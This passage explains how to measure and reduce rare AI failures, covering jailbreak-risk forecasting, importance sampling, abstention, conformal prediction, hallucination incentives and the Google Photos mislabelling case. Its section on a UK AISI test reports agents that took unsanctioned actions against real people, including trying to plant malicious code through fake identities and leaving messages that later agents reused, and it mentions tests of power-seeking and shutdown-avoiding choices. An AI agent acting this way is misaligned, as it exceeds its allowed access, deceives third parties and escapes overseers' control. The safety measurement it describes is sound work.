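| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | forecast |

The worst query in this test of 1,000 queries produces the unwanted behaviour about once in 90 attempts, so a tester who tried each query once could easily have missed it. But the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that produces the behaviour about once in five attempts.

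Many queries that are each unlikely to cause a failure can also add up to a large risk. Jones and colleagues calculate that risk with the earlier formula for the probability of at least one failure, using a different p for each query.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries and used a small part of each to forecast results for the rest. In the main experiments, they prompted a model to write queries meant to obtain dangerous information. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000.

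The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, did worse.

The average error was a factor of about 50. If the 72% were all wrong by no more than a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 on average. But many of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large ratio often meant a small absolute difference.

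Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model that should have stayed in testing. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the forecasts tend to overestimate.

Jones and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose options that increased its own power or kept it from being switched off. They varied the general instructions that adapt a model to a particular job. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. They caution that these choices may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

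All of this assumes test queries come from the same source as queries in real use. The researchers met this condition by splitting one collection of queries at random. But users find new purposes for a model, and people who want harmful answers try another approach when one fails. A beta test with real users would help, but it could not account for later changes in their queries.

The forecasts also covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, about twice as far on that scale as a thousandfold one, and in another of their experiments the forecasts overestimated the true probability by more as the extrapolation increased. It would be safer to treat a forecast for a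 billion queries as a reason to investigate than as an estimate of the failure rate.

### Estimating a rare probability with fewer samples

The method needs a good estimate of p for each query, and measuring a small p takes many samples. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 95% chance that 500 attempts will produce none. To avoid taking so many samples, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, although it could give the same information in many other words.

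Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling, an established technique for rare events, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a copy of the model to give harmful answers often, sampled from the copy, and weighted each answer to correct for the alteration. If the copy was 5,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain answer, that answer counted as 1/5,000 of an answer.

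Suppose the altered copy gives 250 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and each was 5,000 times as likely to come from the copy. The estimate for the original model is

(250 / 500) × (1 / 5,000) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The weights differ from answer to answer, and a few very large ones can make the estimate unstable. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for a copy that gave more harmful answers but otherwise stayed close to the original.

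The researchers report matching the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including about 500 samples for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. They compared their estimates with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per query. At that probability, 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average, and a count of one is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The agreement is more convincing for more common answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison is weak at very low probabilities.

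Their ordinary samples also showed that a model can seem much safer when tested on one answer per request than on many. They put 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained to refuse them. When the model gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

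Rewording a request also sometimes changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The rewordings were written by another model and were not designed to get round the safety training. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability went from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A test that includes only one wording could therefore miss most of the risk, even if real users ask about the same subject.

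Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case in the other 70%, with good results. But they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request could land in both parts, which would make prediction easier than it would be for entirely new requests.

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to a model that a company offers only as an online service. It also depends on another language model to classify answers as harmful. The experiments covered single questions and answers, not agents. An agent's chance of doing harm depends on a long chain of actions and on how websites and people respond, and these are much harder to sample.

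### The UK's 122 test runs with internet access

An accident in July 2026 produced one of the few direct measurements of how often AI agents do something seriously wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet.

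AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The overall rate conceals large differences between the models.

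| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 44 clean runs don't show that the other five models are safe. Even if all five had the same failure rate, it could be as high as about 7%. The 8% figure isn't reliable for the group as a whole either, since a different mix of models would have given a different average.

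A 95% margin of error puts the overall rate between roughly 4% and 15%, assuming the runs were independent. They were not, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. The 10 runs therefore provide less information than 10 separate failures would, and the true margin is wider.

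The test conditions also made such actions more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block misuse. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The agents had no specific instruction against using the internet this way. But the faulty prompt can't explain every case, because some agents went beyond the task even when they had the information to solve it properly.

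The results show that agents can take such actions without anyone telling them to, and that the problem was not rare under these conditions. They do not give a rate for ordinary use. AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, compared with one run in 12 at AISI.

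AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's, but this doesn't mean its agents were that much more dangerous, because the two counts measure different things. Anthropic's runs were supposed to have no internet access, and the incidents became possible only because of a configuration error. An agent in a properly sealed environment can't attack a real organisation. A more useful rate would divide the incidents by the number of runs in which an agent could reach the internet, which can't be determined from the reported total. AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts, while Anthropic's three incidents all involved actual access.

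AISI found its incident through a security alert about unusual traffic, rather than by watching the agents as they worked. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI says it has since tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and revised how it designs evaluations, and can now resume most of them. Fewer agents may reach real targets in future runs because of these changes, even if the models are just as likely to try.

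## Language models that decline to answer, and why a narrower range lowers the error rate

A developer can reduce a system's errors without changing the model by letting it make fewer predictions, just as AISI restricted its agents' internet access without changing the models. A system is wrong less often if it accepts a narrower range of questions, although a forecast needs a wider range of values to be wrong less often.

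### Interval width and the range of predictions

The earlier temperature forecast was a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. An interval that extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, from 34.1 to 41.9 °C, contains the actual temperature 95% of the time, so it is wrong one day in 20. Extending it to 2.58 standard deviations, from 32.8 to 43.2 °C, reduces this to one day in 100, but gives a city less information about what to prepare for. An interval from −50 to 60 °C would almost never be wrong, but it would be too wide to be useful.

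The range of predictions is the set of inputs, possible answers and conditions for which a system gives a prediction. Narrowing this range leaves the remaining predictions as precise as before but lowers coverage, the share of cases on which the system gives a prediction.

A system with fewer possible answers has fewer ways to be wrong. A program that only tells dogs from cats can't mistake a husky for a malamute, and Google Photos could no longer misapply a label once Google had removed it. Limiting inputs and conditions keeps a system close to the examples it learned from, which is one reason to restrict where robotaxis drive. A system that can decline to answer can also skip the cases it is most likely to get wrong.

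Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases. It is right on 99% of the 600 easy cases, 90% of the 300 harder ones and 60% of the 100 hardest.

| Cases answered | Coverage | Errors | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 76 | 7.6% | 0 |
| All but the hardest 100 | 90% | 36 | 4.0% | 60 |
| Only the 600 easy ones | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 330 |

The system is the same in every row. Dropping the hardest cases withholds 1.5 right answers for each error avoided, while dropping the next 300 cases withholds nine for each error avoided.

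The system's confidence in the six remaining wrong answers is as high as its confidence in the 594 easy cases it gets right, so users have the least reason to check those six. If each of them does 1,000 units of harm and each of the other 70 errors does 1 unit, abstention cuts the error rate from 7.6% to 1.0% but reduces total harm only from 6,070 units to 6,000.

Someone may still have to deal with the other 400 cases. If a person handles them and gets 5% wrong, that adds 20 errors, and the whole process gets 26 of the 1,000 cases wrong.

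### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for when to abstain in 1970. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when

p > L / (1 + L)

If an error loses as much as a right answer gains, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 75% if an error loses three times as much, and to 90% if it loses nine times as much. In the example, the system should answer the hardest cases only if L is below 1.5, and the 300 harder ones only if L is below 9.

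The right value of L depends on what the model is used for. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) points out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry.

Using the rule also requires an estimate of p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scale on which, for a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a mistake loses 0.85. This scoring gives a model an incentive to abstain when it is unsure, but does not ensure that the model can tell how likely it is to be right.

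### The risk–coverage curve

A developer who can't assign a value to L can look at every possible threshold instead. The developer ranks the cases from highest to lowest confidence and plots the error rate as coverage grows. Researchers call this plot a risk–coverage curve, where risk means the error rate among the cases answered. In the example, the error rate is 1.0% at 60% coverage, 4.0% at 90% and 7.6% at 100%.

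If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the curve would be flat at 7.6%, because abstention would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion. Coverage and error rate mean little on their own, since a system can get a low error rate by answering only a few easy questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore does not call low coverage a failure without also reporting the error rate.

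*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) provides enough data to draw such a curve for small language models. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 short factual questions. Each model answered every question and then judged whether its own answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert these judgements into probabilities, and kept only the answers whose probability was above a threshold.

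| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | about 53% |
| 50% | 46% | 29% |
| 75% | 17% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% | 11% |

These averages show that the models' judgements of their answers were informative. But at the strictest threshold the models answered only one question in 25, and about one in nine of those answers was still wrong.

### Conformal prediction

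Conformal prediction offers a guarantee about the error rate even if the model's own probabilities are poor. Suppose a developer has a program that labels photographs and will accept an error rate of 10%. The developer sets aside 99 labelled photographs that the program did not train on. For each photograph, the developer calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the program assigned to the correct label, so a high score means the program did badly.

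The developer then sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as a cut-off. For a new photograph, the program lists every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off. A clear picture might get the single label "dog", and a blurred one "dog, wolf or fox". The list contains the correct label at least 90% of the time.

This is because, if the new photograph and the other 99 come from the same source in random order, the new one's score for its correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, for n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the score with rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

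This argument holds however accurate the program is, because a poor program satisfies the guarantee by giving long lists. It does assume that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any of the probabilities. Photographs from a new camera, or patients at a different hospital, can break that assumption.

The 90% guarantee is also an average. A program satisfies it if its lists contain the right label for 95% of the photographs from nine-tenths of its users and only 45% of those from the remaining tenth. If a developer has the program answer only when its list has one label, fewer than 90% of those answers may be right. For example, if 600 of 1,000 lists have one label, all 100 permitted errors could be among those 600, which would make their error rate 17%.

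Moon's experiments show how a threshold can fail when the source of cases changes, though they did not use conformal prediction. He set the correction to the models' probabilities using a collection of trivia questions, then applied it to questions about subjects that ranged from famous to obscure. With a threshold of 75%, the models answered 29% of the new questions and scored worse than if they had answered none. When he set the correction using the second group of questions and applied it to the trivia questions, the models abstained too often.

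### Why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual ways of training and testing language models favour guessing over declining to answer. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible but false statement.

Their argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Imagine a test in which the model has to sort statements into valid and invalid, with half of each. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of false statements the model generates is at least about twice its error rate on this test:

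share of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate on the sorting test − two correction terms

One correction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of invalid ones, which is small for something like a birthday, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. The other is a measure of poor calibration, which this stage of training tends to make small. If nothing in the training text helps with a person's birthday, the model's error rate on the sorting test is close to 50%, so nearly all the birthdays it generates for such people will be wrong.

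Kalai and colleagues estimate the number of such facts from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, the method Good used for unrecorded species. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, they expect the model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts after this stage.

A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would imitate the text badly. Later training could teach a model to abstain only when it is unsure. But developers compare models mainly by accuracy, and an accuracy test gives no points for wrong answers or abstentions. This makes L 0 in Chow's rule, so a model should always guess. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point.

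*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the successor to the 2025 paper, found that only one of ten popular benchmarks gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive to guess is more direct when developers also train a model on a benchmark's questions, because the same scoring then determines the model's rewards.

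### A model that abstains and one that rarely does

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the benchmark Oumi used to test AI Overviews. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
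| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |

The o4-mini model has slightly higher accuracy, but gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher if each error is penalized by more than about 0.04 points. OpenAI reports an error rate of 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which is the share of all questions it answered incorrectly. For someone who has just received an answer from the model, the more relevant figure is 54%, the share of its answers that were wrong.

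The 2026 successor paper reports a similar comparison with GPT-5-mini. By default, the model abstained on 63.2% of the questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When instructed never to abstain, it got 76.7% wrong and 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini got right under the same instructions.

Answering the extra questions therefore produced about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions. About 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those the model gave when allowed to abstain, so it had tended to abstain on questions it was more likely to get wrong.

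### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

OpenAI's proposed remedy is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, already runs a benchmark that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software and other fields. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident, and the models can't search the web. The score is

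100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

A model that always abstained would score 0. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, that would have ranked fourth of 36 models. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score in the paper, 4.8, although other models answered more questions correctly.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. The table combines results from Jackson and colleagues, from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in April and autumn 2026. The share of wrong answers is the share of right answers minus the score.

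| Date | Model | Score | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 36% | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 53% | 40% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% |

Models with more right answers did not always have higher scores. GPT-5.5 had the most right answers in April but came third, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 26. In the autumn results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, although Fable 5.1 had more right answers. Carbon was not among the three most accurate entries, and the third of these got 66% right, so Carbon must have answered no more than about 12% of the questions incorrectly.

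The leaderboard also lists a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. In September, Artificial Analysis found that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%, so the hallucination rate is useful only alongside the share of right answers.

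Subtracting one point per error corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, which is too low for many purposes. If nine points were subtracted per error, Fable 5.1 would score 68 − 9 × 22, or −130 points per 100 questions, for the same answers. But the model might abstain more if the instructions stated that penalty, and researchers have tested whether models do this.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

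The 2026 successor paper tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's questions, with the scoring rule stated in the instructions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

The models scored better when they answered each question twice and abstained if they judged that the two answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, this check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of one point, the check raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

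Moon's small models followed the rule much less closely. With a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models were mostly responding to the wording, so the 91% rate alone does not show that they were weighing the risk of error.

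Moon also told the models how likely their answers were to be correct, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it.

Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at 75%, where it answered 1% of the questions. When he also asked it to reply in a few words, it answered more than 93%. He cautions that these results cover only small open models and one training method. Larger models do respond to thresholds, as the SimpleQA experiment shows, but not precisely. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when its instructions set a threshold of only 10%.

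### Confidence that does not separate right from wrong

Abstention lowers the error rate only to the extent that a system is less confident when it is wrong. In one encouraging result, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions much better than question difficulty did. A 10-percentage-point rise in confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain.

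The wording of an answer is a poorer guide to whether it is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge, such as "I think" or "probably". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. At these rates, a reader who ignored every hedged answer would discard about 17% of answers but reduce the error rate only from about 44% to 40%. The newest agents have a similar weakness on GAIA, where their confidence predicts failures no better than older models' confidence does.

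Some questions have no right answer as written because they leave out essential information. *Wrong with Confidence* includes questions that don't make clear whom or what they refer to. Of 471 attempts by models to answer such questions, only 27 mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption, and 52.0% were wrong.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions. Each of its 20 sets of questions also includes answerable ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The benchmark does not distinguish unanswerable questions from those that are merely too hard for the model, so a model can lose marks for sensibly declining a very hard mathematics problem.

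### Groups that can lose from abstention

Declining to answer can also raise the error rate for some people while lowering the average. In the invented example below, a system first answers all 1,000 cases, then only the 800 it is most confident about.

| | Errors at full coverage | Error rate | Errors after abstention | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 of 900 | 5% | 15 of 760 | 2% |
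| Group B | 20 of 100 | 20% | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Everyone | 65 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 27 of 800 | 3.4% |

The overall error rate has almost halved, but group B now gets far fewer answers, and a larger share of them are wrong. This can happen if the system relies on a cue that works in most cases but leads to errors in the rest. A program that has learned to recognise seabirds partly by the water behind them may misidentify a gull in a field with high confidence. A high confidence threshold then keeps that error and discards correct but low-confidence answers about other gulls in fields.

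*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that letting a model abstain can raise its average accuracy while widening the gaps in accuracy between groups, so a developer who checks only the average may miss the problem. The problem was smaller for models that were equally accurate across groups before they abstained. According to *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, one way to get such a model is to train it to improve its performance on the group where it does worst, instead of its average performance.

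Even if accuracy were equal for both groups, a system that passes the cases it declines to answer to a person would make group B wait for that person in 60% of its cases, compared with 16% for group A. Whether this disadvantages group B depends on how long the wait is and whether the person does better than the system.

### Whether users want a model that abstains

A company may lose customers if its model often declines to answer and a competitor's does not. People's preference for an answer also affects training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that developers train models on human ratings of the models' answers, and that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model can therefore earn better ratings by sounding sure.

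Preferring a guess to no answer is reasonable when an error does little harm. Someone who wants a film's title and can check a suggestion in seconds may welcome a guess with a 30% chance of being right. On SimpleQA, though, o4-mini guessed more often than gpt-5-thinking-mini, which gave users only 2 more right answers per 100 questions and 49 more wrong ones to check.

Users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, as acknowledged in the 2026 successor paper, so a model usually has to infer from the question how much harm an error would do. Under Chow's rule, a model with 80% confidence in an answer should give it if an error would do less than four times as much harm as a right answer would do good. At that confidence, the model should usually name the year a film came out, but not the maximum dose of a drug.

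## Google Photos in 2015 and the removal of a label

Google Photos stores people's pictures and sorts them by what a neural network recognises in them, so users can search for "dog" without having captioned their pictures. Google released it as a separate app in May 2015. Within weeks the app made one of the best-known errors in machine learning, and Google responded by removing one of the labels the app could assign.

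### The error and Google's reply

On 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, noticed that Google Photos had begun sorting his pictures into categories. It had recognised his brother's graduation, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), but it had labelled photographs of him and a friend, both of whom are black, at a concert as "Gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter. The other labels in it, including "airplanes", "skyscrapers" and "bikes", seemed to be right, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*.

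Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer at Google, replied about two hours later and asked permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. A couple of hours after that, he said a fix was on its way. He described the error as "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. A spokeswoman said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry". Alciné still wanted to know what images and people Google had used to train the software.

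By 30 June, Google had removed the gorilla label from the app. Android Authority's *Google apologizes for tagging black people as gorillas in Photos app* (2015) described this as a temporary solution. Zunger said Google was also working on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces and a list of words to be careful about in photos of people.

### What removing a label does

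An image classifier gives every possible label a score, and the app shows the labels that score highest. To correct the classifier, Google would have had to retrain it until pictures of black people no longer scored highly for "gorilla". Removing the label stops the app from repeating the error, but it also stops the app from finding gorillas, and the classifier may still confuse the same pictures.

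Google kept its temporary solution for years. In 2018 a Google spokesperson confirmed to Wired that the company had blocked "gorilla" since 2015 and had more recently blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to DIYPhotography's *There, I fixed it*. In 2023 the New York Times tested the app with 44 images of people, animals and objects, including some primates. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates, but it found a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape by recognizing the text.

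Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* says the block was still in place nearly a decade after the incident, but reports no test of it. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) gives newer evidence of blocking on another subject. In August 2026, searches for "weed", "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned nothing, even for a user who said the drug was legal where he lived, but a search for "hemp" found the pictures. That block seems to act on the words people type, so a synonym gets round it.

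The direct drawback for users is that they can't search for their own pictures of primates. *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* (2019) reports that its author searched Apple's app for gorillas and got no results, despite having photographs of them. An empty result looks the same whether the library contains no gorillas or the app no longer searches for them. If the app displayed a message that it does not search for primates, users would at least know to scroll through their photos instead.

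### Why Google may have judged it right

A Google spokesman said in 2023 that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". A hypothetical example shows how that could be true. Suppose a billion photos include 10,000 of gorillas, of which the app labels 9,000 correctly, and 100 million of black people, of which it labels one in 10 million, or 10 photos, as gorillas. Removing the label prevents those 10 insults but gives up 9,000 correct labels, so it is worthwhile if one insult does more harm than 900 correct labels do good. Without the label, a user looking for a gorilla photo spends perhaps an extra minute scrolling. An insult hurts the people in the picture and, once public, many others, as well as Google's reputation.

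Google could also have kept the label only for pictures in which the classifier was almost certain, a milder fix that it chose in a later case. In 2020 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch found that Google's image-labelling service had labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", but labelled the same hand "tool" once a light overlay covered the skin. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that Google apologised and now shows "gun" only when the classifier is highly certain. But before bringing back "gorilla", Google would have had to be very sure that the classifier was less confident when it was wrong.

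Retraining would also have been slow. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC that a machine would need thousands or millions of examples to catch all the types of error.

That is a good defence of what Google did in the first few days, but a weaker one of still blocking the label eight years later. Two years after the incident, the company had "only patched over the problem", as The Markup later put it. While the label stays blocked, nobody outside the company can check whether the classifier has improved. The same confusion can also produce a different label. When Kayser-Bril tested cartoon characters in Google's labelling service in 2021, darkening their skin got them labelled as animals in most cases.

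### Why a low error rate was no defence

The public saw one screenshot, but Google did not publish how often the app mislabelled people. An error rate probably would not have helped, because it would have counted the gorilla label the same as any other mistake. The app had made similar mistakes before, such as tagging dogs as horses, and Zunger said there had been problems with "people of all races being labelled as dogs", according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015).

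The difference in severity comes from history. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) traces the comparison of black people with apes back to the thirteenth century and notes that it served to justify slavery and colonialism. The label repeated that insult, and it would have meant the same to Alciné even if the app had made no other error in a trillion photos.

### Peng's argument about scale

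In *Will Machine Learning and AI Ever Solve the Last Mile?*, the statistician Roger Peng (2017) explained why large companies have particular trouble with such errors. He wrote after advertisers left YouTube because some of their ads ran beside extremist videos. A Google executive had objected that the problem involved "very very very small numbers" of ads. Peng believed him, but asked how a problem could be small for the company if the whole world knew about it.

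A company like Google is valuable because it reaches billions of people. With that many users, someone will see even the rarest mistake and can post a screenshot. The company needs more data to improve its algorithms, and it gets that data partly by recruiting more users. But more users also make it more likely that someone will spot an error, so the company needs greater accuracy as it grows.

Suppose one in 100 people who see an offensive error publish it, so that 100 such errors produce one public scandal on average. An app that labels a million photos makes 100 of these errors if its error rate is 1 in 10,000, and an app that labels a billion makes just as many at a rate of 1 in 10 million. Google says nearly half a billion people search Google Photos every month.

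Growth doesn't have to produce more scandals, because more data may lower the error rate enough to offset the extra predictions. But if doubling users doubles the predictions and cuts the error rate by only a tenth, the number of errors still rises by 80%.

Peng's argument is about the company's risk, and a user's own risk does not grow with the number of other users. If a thousand small firms split Google's customers and had the same error rate, they would insult just as many people in total, though each firm would rarely have to apologise. The argument is also too strong if it covers every error, because people rarely publicise errors such as a dog labelled as a horse.

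Peng doubted that machine learning would ever detect objectionable videos at an acceptable rate. He expected companies to change their policies instead, so that people had less reason to post such videos. Google's removal of the label similarly avoids the error without making the model more accurate.

### Which errors become public

People share errors because they are shocking or funny, so the errors the public hears about are a biased sample. Suppose an app makes a million labelling errors, of which 10 are offensive. If users publish half of the offensive ones and one in a million of the rest, about five offensive errors and one harmless error become public. Most of the errors a newspaper reader knows about would then be offensive, even though 99.999% of all the errors are not.

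This is another example of the forecaster's dilemma, except that people look at cases because they are newsworthy rather than because the weather was extreme. Google's AI Overviews became notorious for recommending glue on pizza rather than for mundane errors, such as giving the wrong year for a museum's opening.

Despite the bias, one screenshot is enough to prove that an error can happen and to show how bad it is, but no number of screenshots would give the error rate. A lack of reported errors doesn't show that an app is safe either, especially if it works on private photographs, because often only the owner sees the mistake and may prefer to delete it.

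### Whether the error was an outlier

The photographs showed two friends at a concert, which is a very ordinary subject for a photo app. They were not outliers, the statistical term for observations that lie far from the rest of the data, though a company might be tempted to use that word for the error. The error was an outlier in the harm it did, which was far greater than that of an ordinary labelling mistake. It is unknown whether such errors are also unusually rare.

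The pictures may have been unusual compared with the ones Google trained on. PetaPixel reports that Google said it had not included enough photos of black people. If so, the training data was unusual rather than the pictures, and many other people's ordinary photographs would have been at risk of the same error. Calling the error an outlier suggests that it was an isolated accident that needs no further explanation, but somebody would have to check that.

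### Gender Shades and clustered errors

The best-known demonstration of errors concentrated in one group came three years later, in *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. In two existing collections of test photographs, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so they built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale.

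The programs were wrong on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but on no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The photos were posed portraits with even lighting, so poor photography is unlikely to explain the errors.

The make-up of a test set can hide a gap like this. Suppose a program is wrong on 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everyone else. Its overall error rate would be 2.3% on one of the older collections, where darker-skinned women made up only 4.4%, and 8.0% on Buolamwini and Gebru's collection, where they made up 21.3%.

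The companies concerned substantially reduced the gaps after the study came out, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). The shortage of pictures of people with darker skin has lasted longer. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) examined several widely used collections of faces and found that none, including those built to test fairness, had a significant share of the darker skin tones.

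### Telling a chance error from a systematic one

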